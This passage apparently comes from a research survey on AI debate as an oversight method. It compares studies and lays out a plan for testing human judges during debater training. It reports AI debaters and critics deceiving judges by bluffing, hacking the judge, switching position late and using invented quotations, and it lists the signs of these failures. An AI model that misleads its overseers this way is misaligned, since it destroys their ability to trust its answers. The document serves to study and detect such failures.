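Kenton and colleagues point out that the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its easier problems, so it had less to gain from improving at mathematics. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions also has few real errors to report, so bluffing becomes its main way to win. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in their models, training methods and rules.

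Studies also disagree about whether a critic that does not learn during training is useful. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, such a critic gave no improvement over having none. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that optimising the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both. They imitated training by generating many outputs and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. This sometimes overfitted to the judge, but more rounds of debate reduced the problem. A fixed critic belongs in any trial as a comparison because it takes less compute and cannot learn new ways to mislead the judge.

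### Which of these results involved people

| Study | Judges | Pressure on the AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | People | Training, no opponent | People approved more wrong answers |
| Khan and colleagues | People and models | Selection of persuasive drafts | More accurate verdicts |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play* | Model | Training to win debates | Slightly more accurate verdicts |
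| Wells and colleagues | Model | Training of proposer and critic | Better answers, worse verdicts |
| Gould and colleagues | Models | Selection of winning outputs | Better answers; more rounds reduced overfitting |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Model | Training of solver and critic | Less judge hacking |

None of these studies trained debaters against each other with human judges. Cost is one obstacle. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates per training step, so 100 steps took 51,200 debates. At ten minutes per debate, human judges would need more than 8,500 hours, which is over four years of full-time work for one person. A run with model judges cost about $250, including the debaters.

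Model judges are a reasonable guide to how debate can fail, since attacking late, bluffing and writing at length don't depend on who is judging, but they don't reliably show how quickly it fails with human judges. A person would surely notice a solution that impersonates them, but might accept a misleading reading of a genuine quotation that a model would catch.

### A test plan

An organiser can test human judges without having them judge every training debate. A model judge supplies the verdicts used for training, and people judge samples of the debates during training.

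1. **Build the worst-case questions.** Every question needs an answer that the organiser knows and the judges do not. Many should have correct answers that sound wrong, fit a common misconception the wrong way, or depend on a distinction that people blur, such as power and energy. Earlier debates that split the judges are another good source.
2. **Measure the judges before training.** Record accuracy separately for each type of question, and for cases where the system's own answer is right and where it is wrong. Include a group of judges who see no debate.
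3. **Search for a dishonest strategy that wins reliably.** Barnes and colleagues did this with human debaters. With AI debaters, the organiser can generate many dishonest arguments, keep those that beat the model judge, and show them to people with the honest side's best reply.
4. **Repeat the measurement during training.** Save the debaters at several points and have people judge new debates from each version. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 250 verdicts per version. Five versions would need some 210 hours of judging.
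5. **Set the stopping rule in advance.** Otherwise it's tempting to explain away a bad result once the training has been paid for.

The organiser should report judges' accuracy on the type of question they do worst on, but that score can be low by chance. If judges are truly 90% accurate on each of ten types, and the organiser tests each type with 60 cases, the lowest score will typically be about 84%. The organiser should therefore test the worst type again with new cases before drawing conclusions. Confirming a low error rate also takes a large sample. If judges make no errors in 60 cases, the organiser can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that their error rate on that type is below about 5%.

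Several signs of failure have already appeared in experiments.

| Sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| The reward rises while accuracy on known answers falls | Kenton and colleagues, without a critic |
| Judges approve more wrong answers | Wen and colleagues |
| The judge rejects more correct answers | Wells and colleagues |
| One role wins almost every debate | Kenton and colleagues, before they set word limits |
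| The judge's reasons grow shorter and echo a debater | Kenton and colleagues, without a critic |
| A debater changes position in its last turn | Wells and colleagues |
| Statements fill up with emphasis and invented quotations | Kenton and colleagues, with a weakened judge |

Only the first three require questions with known answers. The organiser can watch for the rest on real questions, where a sudden change between two versions of the debaters is a reason to pause training and read transcripts.

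When a test fails, the organiser can go back to an earlier version of the debaters, change the rule that the winning tactic relied on, and train again. The organiser should then test the retrained debaters with new cases and new judges, since the old judges have seen the tactic used on the old cases. Wells and colleagues warn that such repairs may only uncover subtler failures. A pass covers only the strategies that the debaters had found by then, so the organiser has to repeat the test after further training or a change of model.
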